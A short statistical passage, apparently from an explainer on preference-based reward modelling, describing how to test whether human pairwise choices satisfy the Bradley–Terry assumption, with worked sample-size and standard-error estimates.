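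Checking whether log-odds add up requires no reward model, so it tests only the assumption about how people choose. In the example with answers A, B and C, the discrepancy is about 2.0. With 100 people judging each pair, its standard error would be about 0.44, so the test would easily detect it. Detecting a discrepancy of 0.4 between responses of similar popularity would take about 400 people per pair.

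The test also needs a fair baseline, because a small sample can produce apparent cycles by chance. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' choices between films, compares the number of cycles with the number in choices simulated from fitted Bradley–Terry scores. A similar study of 100 prompts, with three answers each and 100 people per pair, would need 30,000 judgements, fewer than half as many as Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020.
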